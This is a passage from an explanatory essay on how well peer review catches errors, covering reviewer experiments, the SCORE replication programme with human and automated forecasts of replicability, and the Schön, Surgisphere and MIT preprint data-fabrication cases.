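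People also miss errors when finding them is the whole task. In 2015 Graham Cole and colleagues published a study in which 260 readers, from medical students to professors, searched the tables and figures of a published trial report for results that contradicted each other. Together the readers found 39 discrepancies, none of them planted, but the average reader missed 95% of them and most readers found none. The participants were volunteers rather than reviewers with several weeks to read the paper, so the figure may exaggerate how much a careful reviewer would miss. However, they didn't have to judge the paper, so they had no reason to stop looking once they had found enough errors to reach a verdict.

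### One error in one paper at AI conferences

Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and his colleagues used the method at leading AI conferences between 2022 and 2024. Slides from NeurIPS's *The Role of AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2025) describe the design. The team wrote a paper and made three variants of it, each with one major error in a claimed key contribution. They put the errors in the main text because reviewers may skip appendices. With the program chairs' cooperation, the variants went through the normal process and received 79 reviews.

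Very few reviewers questioned the erroneous part. In *Nihar Shah on LLMs, peer review and science integrity*, Makkuni (2025) reports from a talk by Shah that 54 reviewers made no comment on it, 19 thought it was sound and one found it suspicious. These add up to 74 of the 79 reviews, leaving five unexplained. The slides also mention one reviewer who apparently both questioned the part and called it sound. Even if this reviewer is among the 19 and all five unexplained reviews questioned the error, only seven of the 79 reviews (9%) did so.

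Makkuni links the counts to the most blatant of the three errors. But 79 is the number of reviews in the whole experiment, so the counts probably include the two subtler errors, and the detection rate for the blatant one may have been higher.

Greenhalgh's explanation is less convincing here than at the *BMJ*. Some of the 54 reviewers who did not mention the flaw may have stopped once they had found another weakness, such as a lack of novelty. But the 19 who described the flawed part as sound had looked at it, or at least wrote as if they had. The experiment's main limitation is that it used a single paper, and Shah warns against generalising from it.

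### How much additional reviewers help

Journals and conferences rarely rely on one reviewer, and several people should find more errors than one. Suppose each reviewer has a 0.29 chance of finding a given error, as on the first *BMJ* paper, and that the reviewers' chances are independent. Each misses the error with probability 0.71, so the probability that at least one of three finds it is

1 − 0.71³ ≈ 0.64

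On this assumption, three reviewers would together find between five and six of the nine major errors. They would have only about a 2% chance of finding all nine. It would take nine reviewers to have a 95% chance of finding a given error.

The true figure is probably lower, because reviewers tend to find the same errors. An average of 0.29 can conceal large differences between errors. Suppose that three of the nine are fairly easy, so that each reviewer finds them with probability 0.63, and that the other six are hard, with a probability of 0.12. The average is still 0.29. The table shows the share of all nine errors that a group of reviewers would then find:

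| Number of reviewers | All errors equally hard | Three easy errors and six hard ones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 29% |
| 3 | 64% | 53% |
| 9 | 95% | 79% |

The second and third reviewers spend much of their effort finding easy errors that the first already found. If some errors are invisible to everyone with a certain training, adding more reviewers with that training will not catch them.

The way authors present a paper can also make all its reviewers less alert at once. *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a summary from the European Association of Science Editors (EASE), describes an experiment in which 210 reviewers at two orthopaedics journals each received one of two versions of the same trial report. The methods were identical, but the treatment worked in one version and made no difference in the other. Reviewers found more errors in the version with no difference, gave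 its methods lower scores and were less likely to recommend publishing it. If a welcome result makes each reviewer less critical, adding a third reviewer helps less than the calculation suggests.

Choosing reviewers from different specialties works in the other direction, and such a group could even beat the figure for independent reviewers.

### Checklists and dedicated reporting reviewers

Another option is to give one person a narrower task. Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FLAWS*, cite evidence that people who judge several criteria at once judge each less well. A reviewer assessing a trial's importance, design, analysis and writing in a few hours may never check whether the authors reported everything they should have.

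In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues (2019) tested reviewers who used an online tool called COBPeer. Its questions come from CONSORT, a guideline on what reports of randomised trials should contain, and cover eight items, including how the researchers randomised patients, who knew which treatment each patient received, and what harms occurred. A ninth question asks whether the trial's primary outcome, the main result it set out to measure, differs from the one the researchers had registered. Researchers who switch outcomes after seeing the data can easily report a success that is due to chance.

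Chauvin and colleagues used the original manuscripts of 119 trials that later appeared in 24 medical journals. For each manuscript, one early-career researcher who had never reviewed a trial took a short online course and then worked through the checklist, with instructions to spend no more than 30 minutes on it. The team compared the answers with all the first-round comments from the journal's own reviewers, who averaged 2.5 per manuscript. Pairs of experts in systematic reviews decided which items were in fact inadequate.

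| | One trainee with COBPeer | The journal's reviewers together |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate items flagged, out of 421 | 352 (84%) | 80 (19%) |
| Adequate items flagged, out of 650 | 241 (37%) | 131 (20%) |
| Share of flags that were correct | 59% | 38% |

The trainees found more than four times as many problems as the journal's reviewers. They also raised more false positives, about two per manuscript compared with about one. When the experts rechecked all 372 false positives without knowing who had raised them, they changed their minds about only eight.

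The journals' reviewers flagged adequate items about as often as inadequate ones, so their comments gave an editor almost no information about which items were incomplete. They rarely reported switched outcomes but were right more often than not when they did, noticing four of the 36 switches and raising two false alarms. The trainees noticed 22 switches and raised 19 false alarms.

The comparison does not show that beginners are better reviewers than experts. The trainees only had to look for specific items, while the journals' reviewers had to assess the whole paper, and some may have noticed a gap without thinking it worth mentioning. All the manuscripts were eventually published, so the sample excluded the worst submissions. A fully reported trial can still be badly designed, which this checklist would not reveal.

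The checklist seems well suited to omissions, which are easy to overlook because nothing on the page looks wrong. AI reviewers also have trouble with them. In Litvak's *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), several systems together caught 93 of 100 planted errors, and the seven they all missed were omissions.

The false positives were concentrated in a few items. Two of them, harms and participant flow (how many patients entered, left and completed the trial), produced 107 of the 241. Trainees flagged harms reporting in 113 of the 119 manuscripts, while the experts considered it inadequate in only 71, so the flag barely distinguished inadequate reporting from adequate reporting. The trainees had also struggled with these items during the course, correctly answering 41% of the practice questions on harms and 32% of those on participant flow. They had all got registration right in the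 course, and they judged it almost perfectly in the manuscripts, where they only had to check for a registration number.

Chauvin and colleagues propose having junior researchers check the reporting first, so that senior reviewers can concentrate on the science. Authors would then have to answer more objections, and about 40% of them would be mistaken if the trainees did no better than in the study. An editor could reduce that burden by limiting the checklist to questions with clear answers, or by using only trainees who had passed the course, which the study did not require.

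## Repeating published studies: the SCORE programme

A reviewer who finds nothing wrong with a study may still approve a false result, because chance alone can produce one. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, argued that this happens far more often than scientists assume. The essay helped draw attention to what many now call the replication crisis, the discovery that a large share of published results do not hold up when someone repeats the study.

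### How sound studies produce false findings

*An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values* (Colquhoun, 2014) shows that more than 5% of discoveries can be false when researchers use the usual significance threshold of 0.05. In its example, researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true. If their studies have 80% power, they detect 80 of the 100 real effects. At the 0.05 threshold, 45 of the 900 false hypotheses also give a significant result, so 45 of the 125 apparent discoveries, or 36%, are wrong.

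Ioannidis gives the general formula. If R is the number of true hypotheses tested for each false one, then

share of significant findings that are true = (power × R) / (power × R + 0.05)

In the example R is 100/900, or 1/9, and the formula gives 64%. True findings outnumber false ones only if power × R is greater than 0.05, which here requires a power above 45%. Many studies are too small to reach that level.

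The calculation so far assumes that researchers report every result exactly as planned. In practice they can try several outcomes, subgroups or statistical models and report the one that worked. Ioannidis represents this with a second quantity, the share of analyses that should have come out negative but that researchers present as positive. The table shows how much each assumption matters:

| 1,000 hypotheses tested | True findings | False findings | Share false |
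|---|---|---|---|
| 100 true, 80% power | 80 | 45 | 36% |
| 100 true, 35% power | 35 | 45 | 56% |
| 100 true, 80% power, a tenth of negative results presented as positive | 82 | about 131 | 61% |
| 500 true, 80% power | 400 | 25 | 6% |

Selective publication makes things worse. If ten teams independently test the same false hypothesis, the chance that at least one gets a significant result is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If only that team writes a paper, the manuscript describes a single well-run study, and reviewers can't tell from it that nine other teams found nothing.

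Goodman and Greenland (2007), in a reply also titled *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, agreed that there are more false claims than many people suppose, but found "a degree of circularity" in the proof. They argued that Ioannidis's model lets even a good study provide only modest evidence, so it partly assumes the conclusion that most findings are false. Another weakness is that the result depends on the proportion of hypotheses that are true. If half are true, as in the last row of the table, false findings are rare. Nobody knows the real proportion for any field, so the calculation can't establish how many published findings are false, and someone has to repeat the studies to find out.

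### From psychology to SCORE

In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of psychologists, published its attempts to replicate 100 findings from the 2008 issues of three psychology journals. Only 25% of the social psychology replications succeeded, according to Replication Index's *Predicting Replication Outcomes* (2021). The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology later repeated preclinical cancer experiments, with similarly disappointing results. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) report that in earlier projects in those fields, about half of the well-powered replications gave a significant result in the original direction, and the effects were on average about half as large as in the original studies.

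Most of these projects covered one discipline and a fairly small number of papers. SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence) was broader. The US defence research agency DARPA funded it from 2019, and the non-profit Center for Open Science coordinated much of the work. *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (Center for Open Science, 2026) describes how the programme's 865 researchers drew claims from 3,900 papers published between 2009 and 2018 in 62 journals, in fields including economics, psychology, education and criminology. *Nature* published the main results in April 2026.

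### Repeating the analysis on the same data

The least demanding test is reproducibility, which means that the same analysis of the same data gives the published result. Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, sampled 600 papers and could get the authors' data for only 144 of them (24%), including data supplied on request. For 38 others, they could rebuild the dataset from original sources such as census records.

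Analysts assessed 143 papers. About 54% reproduced precisely, and 74% did so at least approximately, meaning that the statistics came within 15% of the published values and the p-values within 0.05. When authors had shared both data and code, 91% of papers reproduced at least approximately and 77% precisely, compared with 38% and 11% when analysts had to rebuild the dataset themselves.

A rebuilt dataset can give a different result even when the paper's numbers are correct, because methods sections often leave out small decisions, such as how the authors handled missing answers, and another analyst may guess differently. The low figures for rebuilt datasets therefore don't mean that most of those papers contain wrong numbers, but a reader can't distinguish an undocumented decision from a mistake. For about three quarters of the papers, a reader checking the calculations would not have had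 the authors' data.

Data sharing varies widely by field. Data were available for 54% of papers in political science, 39% in economics and 3% in education, according to the accepted manuscript of the reproducibility paper, whose counts differ slightly from the published ones. Many journals have since tightened their rules, so newer papers may share data more often. Checking may also become easier. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) had language models reanalyse 180 published studies and concluded that the models can support systematic audits but not replace expert judgment.

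### Other reasonable analyses

A correct calculation can still depend on choices that another competent researcher would have made differently. To measure robustness to such choices, a team led by Balazs Aczel took one claim from each of 100 studies and gave the data for each claim to at least five analysts, who each decided how to test it. Other researchers then assessed whether the analyses were statistically appropriate.

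*Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports that 34% of the reanalyses found an effect within 0.05 of the original paper's on Cohen's d, which expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations. When the tolerance was widened to 0.20, 57% did. The analysts' conclusions differed less than their effect sizes. Of the reanalyses, 74% supported the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite effect.

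A reviewer normally sees one analysis and judges whether it is reasonable. These results suggest that even when a reviewer correctly judges an analysis to be reasonable, there is about a one in four chance that another analyst would have reached a different conclusion from the same data.

### Testing the claims on new data

Replicability is the hardest of the three tests, because it requires new evidence. Tyner and colleagues selected papers at random, but could repeat a study only if they found a team with the right skills and resources. They began work on 198 papers and finished 164, covering 274 claims. Some teams collected new data and others used existing data that the original authors had not analysed. Each team used the original materials where it could, and other researchers reviewed its plan before it began.

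The most common criterion for replication is a significant result with the same pattern as the original. By that criterion, 49.3% of the papers replicated (95% confidence interval 43.8% to 54.7%). This figure gives each paper equal weight, however many of its claims the teams tested. Of the 274 claims tested, 151 (55.1%) replicated. In about 10% of the papers' results, the replication was significant but had a different pattern.

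The effects were also smaller in the replications, with a median correlation of 0.10, compared with 0.25 in the original studies. A correlation of 0.25 accounts for about 6% of the variation in an outcome, and one of 0.10 for 1%, so a typical relationship was much weaker than readers of the original papers would have thought. Success rates by discipline ranged from 42.5% in economics to 63.1% in education, but the samples were small (13 papers in education), so the differences could easily be due to chance.

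The 49.3% replication rate depends on what counts as success. Tyner and colleagues tried 13 criteria, which gave rates from 28.6% to 74.8%, with a median that was also 49.3%. The lowest rate comes from checking whether the original effect falls inside the replication's confidence interval. A replication can fail this test even when it finds a clear effect of a different size. The highest rate comes from pooling the original and new data and checking whether the combined result is significant. This test is too generous, since every original result was positive.

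### Why a failed replication does not refute a study

Some decline in effect size was inevitable even if every original study was honest and well run. The teams only tried to replicate positive results, and a study is more likely to give a positive result when chance has exaggerated its effect. That exaggeration tends to disappear when the study is repeated. In Colquhoun's simulations of experiments with a power of about 0.8, statistically significant results overestimated the true effect by 14% on average, and the overestimate grows as power falls.

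This also makes the replications less powerful than they look. Their median power was 99.6%, but that is the chance of detecting an effect as large as the original paper reported. A replication with 545 observations, the median sample size, is almost certain to detect a correlation of 0.25. If the true correlation is 0.10, the chance is only about 65%, so about a third of such replications would fail even though the effect exists.

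A replication may also contain mistakes or differ from the original in a way that matters. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 study of American political behaviour that used Barack Obama as a stimulus. Someone repeating it now could use Obama again, the current president or the leader of the participants' own country, and the right choice depends on which features of the original were essential.

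Vu and Faridani (2026), in *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, estimated how much one replication should change a reader's mind. For a finding in experimental economics with a p-value of exactly 0.05, they estimated that a new study of the same size has only a 25% chance of giving another significant result. They put the chance that the true effect is close to zero at 16% before any replication. A failed replication raises this to just 21%, because failure was likely anyway, while a successful one lowers it to 2%.

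In experimental social science, where they estimate that real effects are smaller, the chance that such a finding reflects almost no real effect is 76% before a replication and 82% after a failed one. SCORE's failed replications should be stronger evidence than this, though still far from proof, because they usually had larger samples than the original studies, with a median of 545 against 206.

A successful replication also does not prove that a claim is true. If the original study and its replication use the same faulty measure, researchers can get the same number in both and misinterpret it both times. SCORE's results are therefore a poor guide to how many papers are false, but a much better one to how far a reader should trust the size and certainty of a single published result.

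### Whether people can predict what will replicate

Every paper in SCORE had already been accepted by a journal, so the replications can't show how many bad papers reviewers kept out. But their results can be used to check expert judgment. Before the results were known, two teams asked people to predict which claims would replicate.

The repliCATS project, led by Fiona Fidler at the University of Melbourne, had groups discuss each claim using a set procedure, then combined their estimates mathematically. Replication Markets ran surveys and prediction markets, where participants traded contracts whose value depended on whether a claim replicated. The organisers treated the market price as the probability of replication, so a price of 70 cents on a one-dollar contract meant a 70% chance. Most participants were academics, from undergraduates to emeritus professors. Most were in early or mid-career,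 according to Social Science Space's *Using Prediction Markets to Forecast Replication Across Fields* (2020).

Together the projects covered 3,000 papers, but Mody and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers*, could check the forecasts against only 37 high-powered replications:

| Median (range) | Replication Markets | repliCATS |
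|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 73% (68–76%) | 68% (59–78%) |
| AUC | 0.76 (0.72–0.82) | 0.76 (0.68–0.81) |

AUC is the probability that a claim that replicated had received a higher forecast than one that did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect forecasts give 1.

The Center for Open Science's announcement cites only the best figures, 76% for repliCATS and 78% for Replication Markets. The two figures seem to be swapped, since 76% is the top of the range for the markets. The medians are a fairer summary because researchers could identify the best metric only after they knew the outcomes. With only 37 replications, the markets' 73% is consistent with a true accuracy anywhere between about 57% and 85%.

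These percentages mean little without a baseline. About half of SCORE's papers replicated, so someone who gave the same answer every time would be right about half the time. The baseline is higher where replications usually fail. According to Replication Index, the success rate in social psychology is 25%, so someone who always predicted failure would be right 75% of the time.

Earlier projects support the SCORE result. Four earlier sets of markets, covering 103 replications, were also right 73% of the time, according to an analysis summarised by Twardy (2021) in *Predicting replicability*. However, forecasters tend to overestimate how often studies replicate. *Replication Markets in the Social and Behavioural Sciences* puts their average belief about ten percentage points above the actual rate.

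### What the forecasters know

The evidence suggests that forecasters rely more on clues anyone could learn to use than on deep knowledge of a field. In *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, 233 people without a PhD in psychology judged whether 27 prominent findings would replicate. They were right 59% of the time from a description of the finding, and 67% when they also learned how strong the original evidence was. Marcoci, Wilkinson and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims*, had groups of experts and novices assess claims from COVID-19 preprints, and concluded that judging the credibility of some findings may not require expertise.

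Vu and Faridani removed human judgment altogether. Their model predicts replication from the original test statistic, the typical strength of results in the same literature and the size of the planned replication. They compared it with prediction markets on 70 studies from earlier replication projects, using the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

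| Brier score | Model | Prediction markets |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental economics | 0.188 | 0.226 |
| Psychology | 0.243 | 0.243 |
| Experimental social science | 0.217 | 0.190 |
| All, each field weighted equally | 0.216 | 0.220 |

The overall difference is too small to show that the model is better, and the markets did better in social science. But the traders had no overall advantage, even though they could read the papers and had information about the topic and the authors that the model lacked. The p-value probably already reflected much of what they knew.

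The scores are also not very good. The markets' score of 0.220 is only 12% better than the score for answering 50% every time, and in psychology both methods barely beat that baseline. People can sort claims into more and less reliable ones, but their forecasts for individual papers remain very uncertain.

### Automated forecasts

SCORE also funded three automated assessment systems. Synthetic Markets used trading programs in place of people, and other teams built MACROSCORE and A+. Their methods included scoring measurable features of a paper, analysing the structure of its arguments and reasoning over networks of linked facts. Rajtmajer and colleagues (2026) report in *Innovations In Machine Assessment Of Replicability* that the systems could imitate the overall spread of human forecasts to a modest degree but failed to distinguish claims that replicated from those that did not.

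The developers had built the systems to predict what human experts would say, partly because few replication results were available for training. Even a system that perfectly imitates forecasters who are right 70% of the time will repeat their errors. The failure is therefore weak evidence about what a system trained on actual replication results could do.

Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, trained a later version of the trading programs on the outcomes of 402 replications and tested it in 2023 on 30 new ones from SCORE. They conclude that markets combining programs with human traders mostly matched or beat markets of programs alone. The results for individual claims are less encouraging. The program-only markets predicted that all 30 claims would replicate, and 17 did, so the same score could be had by guessing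 success every time. The mixed markets were right on 16. Markets with only human traders were run for 15 of the claims, and their final prices pointed the right way on nine. The samples are too small for any of these differences to mean much.

The most recent test is the Predicting Replicability Challenge, a public competition that the Center for Open Science ran in three rounds in 2025 and 2026. Teams could use any automated method, including language models. They received the text of each claim, details of the article and, where available, key statistics such as the effect size and p-value. For each claim, they returned a probability that it would replicate (Center for Open Science, *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, 2025).

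| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims scored | 132 | 130 | 41 |
| Teams | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Teams that beat a constant 50% forecast | 0 | 15 | 8 |
| Gap in replication rate between the top-rated and bottom-rated fifths of claims | 4 points | about 45 points | 32 points |

In round 1 the forecasts were little better than chance. Teams then received the outcomes for those claims as training data, and in round 2 about 78% of the top-rated claims replicated, compared with about 33% of the bottom-rated ones. *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, a preprint on the first two rounds, reports that median accuracy rose from 51% in round 1 to 63% in round 2, and median AUC from 0.53 to 0.66. The typical entry was therefore still less accurate than the human forecasters in SCORE, although according to the preprint the best models matched or beat earlier attempts on some comparisons.

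Round 3 was a harder test of whether the methods generalise, because its claims came from a health behaviour project outside SCORE. The models could still tell more replicable claims from less replicable ones, but they were overconfident, and nearly half the teams did worse than a forecast that gave every claim the same probability. According to *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results*, the teams may have expected replication rates as high as those in the earlier rounds, 52% and 55%, but the rate in round 3 was 46%. The small number of claims also makes the result noisy. Before round 3, the Center for Open Science wrote in *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results* that automated forecasts would need to score consistently below 0.20 to be a viable way of evaluating research.

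### What reviewers could have known

The journals in SCORE published some claims that replicated and some that did not, and people who later read the same papers could partly tell which were which. So the journals had not used all the available information about reliability when deciding what to publish. To see how much this information might help, suppose a journal has 100 papers ready to publish, of which 50 would replicate, and forecasters are right about 73% of each group. If the journal publishes only the papers they expect to replicate, it will publish 50, of which 36 or 37 replicate, and reject 13 or 14 others that would have replicated.

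The original reviewers weren't necessarily careless. Forecasters only had to judge whether a result would appear again in new data, while reviewers also had to consider importance, originality and writing. The forecasts pooled several people's estimates, which cancels out some individual errors, whereas a paper rarely has more than a few reviewers. The forecasters also worked after the replication crisis had taught researchers to distrust surprising results with weak statistics, which many reviewers of papers from 2009 had not yet learned to do. Some reviewers may have raised the right doubts and been overruled by an editor.

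Still, the p-value, which nearly every paper reports, seems to be the most important clue to whether a finding will replicate. Journals tend to treat a p-value just below 0.05 as a pass, but Vu and Faridani estimate that lowering the p-value from 0.10 to 0.05 raises the chance of a successful same-sized replication by only three to six percentage points. In experimental economics, a finding needs a p-value below 0.00006 to have an 80% chance, and only three of the 18 studies in their sample met that standard. They don't recommend this threshold as a rule for publication, because it would discard useful evidence and shut out fields where very large samples are impossible.

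An editor could instead ask reviewers for the probability that a result would replicate and print their estimate with the paper. That would warn readers about a doubtful finding without suppressing it. But it would not cover everything a reader needs to know. SCORE's researchers found that reproducibility, robustness, replicability and other signs of credibility were only weakly related, so a paper that passes one test may well fail another.

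## Fabricated data in leading journals: Schön and Surgisphere

The people who replicated and forecast results for SCORE could assume that nearly all the original authors had collected the data they described. An author who invents data can still write a manuscript with a suitable method, a clear argument and an important conclusion. Two scandals, one in physics and one in medicine, involved some of the most selective journals in science.

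### Schön's transistors

Between 2000 and 2002 Jan Hendrik Schön, a German physicist at Bell Labs, reported spectacular results with organic materials. Most involved a field-effect transistor, in which a voltage applied across a thin insulating layer draws electric charge to the surface of a crystal. Schön claimed that a high enough voltage turned crystals that normally conduct poorly into superconductors, which carry current without resistance. He also reported an organic laser and transistors made from a single layer of molecules.

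At his peak, Schön was submitting four or five articles a month, according to David Kaiser's 2009 review in American Scientist of *Plastic Fantastic*, Eugenie Samuel Reich's book on the case. *Nature* and *Science* had published 15 of his papers by July 2002, according to Times Higher Education's *Top journals tarnished in fallout from alleged physics fraud* (2002).

Other laboratories could not repeat the work. *Lessons from Schon* (2009), a summary of Reich's findings, says that scientists in at least a dozen laboratories tried to build on it, wasting millions of dollars of US government research money. One obstacle was the insulating layer, which had to withstand electric fields of up to about 80 million volts per centimetre to produce superconductivity. A group at Los Alamos National Laboratory found that its layers broke down at about 15 million.

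These failures did not expose Schön, because they gave his colleagues little ground for accusing him of fraud. The crystals had to be extremely pure, and he made the insulating layers himself, on a machine at his old university in Konstanz, Germany. Physicists who failed could easily conclude that they lacked his skill or his equipment.

### The identical noise

In spring 2002 the physicists Julia Hsu and Lynn Loo found duplicated data while preparing a patent application that drew on one of Schön's papers. Researchers at Bell Labs alerted Lydia Sohn of Princeton University to two of his papers, one in *Nature* and one in *Science*. Physics Today's *Bell Labs Convenes Committee to Investigate Questions of Scientific Misconduct* (2002) explains that the papers described transistors made from different materials, yet parts of their curves were identical, including the supposedly random noise.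 Paul McEuen of Cornell University then found a stretch of the same noise in a third paper, on another material.

Two experiments governed by the same physics can produce the same overall curve, but they should not produce the same noise. If the noise at each of 20 points is equally likely to fall at any of ten distinguishable heights, two independent measurements would match at every point with a probability of 10⁻²⁰. Schön told the journals that he had mixed up his figures and, according to Salon (2002), offered substitutes. That was a believable excuse for one duplicated figure, but Sohn and McEuen soon had suspicions about figures in six papers.

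Bell Labs appointed a committee of five scientists under Malcolm Beasley of Stanford University. The committee examined 24 allegations and found misconduct in 16 (Beasley, Datta and colleagues, *Report of the Investigation Committee on the Possibility of Scientific Misconduct*, 2002). Schön had deleted almost all his raw data, reportedly because his computer lacked space, and had no working devices left to test. The committee got much of its evidence from electronic drafts of his papers, which still contained the numbers behind the graphs.

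Physics Today's *Investigation Finds that One Lucent Physicist Engaged in Scientific Misconduct* (2002) gives several examples. In a figure on superconductivity in a plastic, two curves that should have come from separate measurements matched at all but one point when the committee divided one of them by 3.96. A preprint on the insulating layers reported results so precise that they would have required 5,000 measurements. In a paper on carbon-60, Schön had replaced part of the data with a mathematical function, and he told the committee, "I felt that a smoother curve would look much better."

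McEuen had found the copied curves by comparing published figures, but he had not known that Schön had also invented data. Even a physicist who already suspected fraud could see only part of it from the papers.

### What Schön's co-authors and reviewers knew

The committee cleared all of Schön's co-authors of misconduct. With minor exceptions, Schön had made the devices, measured them and processed the data alone, and no colleague had witnessed any of the most significant results. The committee was less certain whether the co-authors had done enough to check the work, and found no accepted standard to judge them by. Its main doubt was about Bertram Batlogg, the senior co-author. He had asked for more data and experimental details, but the committee thought he might have insisted on more, given how extraordinary the results were. It left it to others to decide whether the journals' reviewers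 should have caught the fraud.

Reviewers had the text and figures of one manuscript at a time. The most obvious duplications were between papers in different journals, so reviewers could not find them in any single manuscript. Raw data files, or a colleague in the room during a measurement, would have been much more useful. The physicist Leo Kouwenhoven told Delta, the newspaper of Delft University of Technology, that reviewers never know how researchers acquired their data, but that people at Bell Labs could have walked in whenever Schön was supposedly doing an experiment.

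The reviewers asked good questions, and this helped Schön. In correspondence that Reich obtained about 17 of his submissions, reviewers asked whether he had checked for a particular effect or measured a particular quantity, and he came back with the results they expected. Kaiser writes in American Scientist that the referee reports showed Schön exactly what it would take to convince sceptics.

Reich found that editors often sent Schön's papers through fewer rounds of review than usual. His papers in *Science* appeared more than 25% faster than average, and the journal accepted at least one on a single referee's report, against its own policy. More rounds might have exposed a contradiction or given Schön more advice.

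*Science* withdrew eight of Schön's papers in autumn 2002 at his co-authors' request. The Los Angeles Times' *Published Papers of Discredited Scientist Withdrawn* described this as the journal's largest block retraction up to then. *Nature* retracted seven more the following year.

### Surgisphere's hospital database

Surgisphere was a small American company whose founder, the surgeon Sapan Desai, said it held electronic health records from hospitals around the world. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, such records seemed to offer answers long before clinical trials could. On 1 May 2020 the *New England Journal of Medicine* published a study based on the database. The study linked heart disease, but not the drugs used to treat it, to a higher risk of death from COVID-19.

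Three weeks later, *The Lancet* published *Hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine with or without a macrolide for treatment of COVID-19* (Mehra, Desai and colleagues, 2020), which covered 96,032 patients from six continents. The paper reported about 30% more deaths than expected among patients who received either of the two malaria drugs. The World Health Organization stopped recruiting patients to the hydroxychloroquine arm of its trial, the British regulator asked for a pause in other trials, and France changed its treatment advice.

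According to a *Guardian* investigation described in Medical Brief's *Grave medical journal failures force peer review rethink*, no reviewer of the *New England Journal* study saw the raw data. But the *Lancet* manuscript's list of author contributions was a warning because, as Marshall (2020) points out in *Fixing chains of trust in health research*, it showed that the study depended on one author's access to the data. The other authors could not catch a problem in data they had not seen, so their names added little assurance.

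Outside readers found many more warnings within days. James Watson, a statistician at a research unit in Thailand, organised an *Open letter to MR Mehra, SS Desai, F Ruschitzka, and AN Patel* (2020), which had 201 signatories by 28 May. Its ten concerns included these:

| Reported in the *Lancet* paper | Why readers doubted it |
|---|---|
| COVID-19 deaths in five Australian hospitals | More than all the hospital deaths from the disease in Australia over the same period |
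| Cases and deaths in African hospitals | Nearly 25% of the continent's cases and 40% of its deaths, all in hospitals with sophisticated electronic monitoring |
| Average daily doses of hydroxychloroquine | 100 mg above the US regulator's recommendation, though 66% of the data came from North America |
| 49 Australians on chloroquine and 50 on hydroxychloroquine | Chloroquine is hard to obtain in Australia and needs special authorisation |
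| Narrow confidence intervals for Australia | They implied about twice as many deaths as the paper reported |

The last of these needs only arithmetic. The precision of an estimated difference in death rates depends mainly on the number of deaths, and doubling that number narrows the confidence interval by a factor of about 1.4. A reader can therefore calculate from the interval the smallest number of deaths that could have produced it.

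Reviewers could have made these checks without patient records, by comparing the manuscript with public death counts and local knowledge of how hospitals prescribe. It is therefore harder to argue here than in Schön's case that they had no means of detecting the problem. Hundreds of readers are more likely than three reviewers to include someone with that knowledge. If each reader has a 1% chance of recognising a decisive inconsistency, three reviewers have a 3% chance of catching it, while 200 readers have an 87% chance. Few papers attract that much attention, though, and this one did because it was affecting patients' treatment.

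Surgisphere replied that it had mistakenly put one Asian hospital in the Australian group. *The Lancet* published a correction, which left the findings unchanged. Watson told The BMJ that the correction addressed only one of the ten concerns (*Covid-19*, 2020).

Desai's three co-authors then commissioned an independent audit. Surgisphere refused to give the auditors the full dataset or its contracts with hospitals, citing confidentiality. The co-authors retracted the *Lancet* paper on 4 June, 13 days after publication, because they could "no longer vouch for the veracity of the primary data sources". Their statement appears in *Thank you James Watson thank you Peter Ellis* (2020), a blog post by the statistician Andrew Gelman, who wanted the journal to credit the outside critics. The *New England Journal* study was retracted the same day.

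Before publication, the journal could have made the request that ended the affair. It could have asked for the names of a few participating hospitals and called them, without inspecting all 96,032 records. A refusal to name any would have been a reason to reject the paper.

An earlier preprint based on Surgisphere's database had also shown a sign of trouble. *Ivermectin and the Integrity of Healthcare Evidence During COVID-19* describes this preprint, from April 2020, in which 0.7% of patients who took the antiparasitic drug ivermectin died, compared with 18.6% of those who did not. That would be a 96% reduction in deaths, an enormous effect for any drug. The preprint's authors soon replaced it with a version that compared matched patients.

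### A preprint on AI and materials discovery

Experts can also endorse doubtful data before a journal has made a decision. In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted the preprint *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. It reported that a large American company had introduced an AI tool to 1,018 scientists in its materials laboratory, in random order. Scientists with the tool supposedly discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents. Two of MIT's best-known economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, publicly praised the work, and Toner-Rodgers submitted it to the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*.

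In January 2025 a computer scientist with experience in materials science asked Acemoglu and Autor how the tool worked and how a laboratory he had never heard of could have gained so much from it. They could not resolve his doubts, so they took them to MIT, which carried out a confidential review. In May 2025 MIT said it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked for the preprint to be withdrawn. It cited student privacy and did not publish its findings, so the public record does not establish how the data came about.

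The economists had the skills to judge the study's design, a randomised rollout, which is a strong method. The doubts came from someone familiar with materials laboratories. The preprint did not name the company, as is common in research on confidential business data, so readers could not call the company to ask whether the experiment had taken place.

### Why fabrication is harder to catch than a mistake

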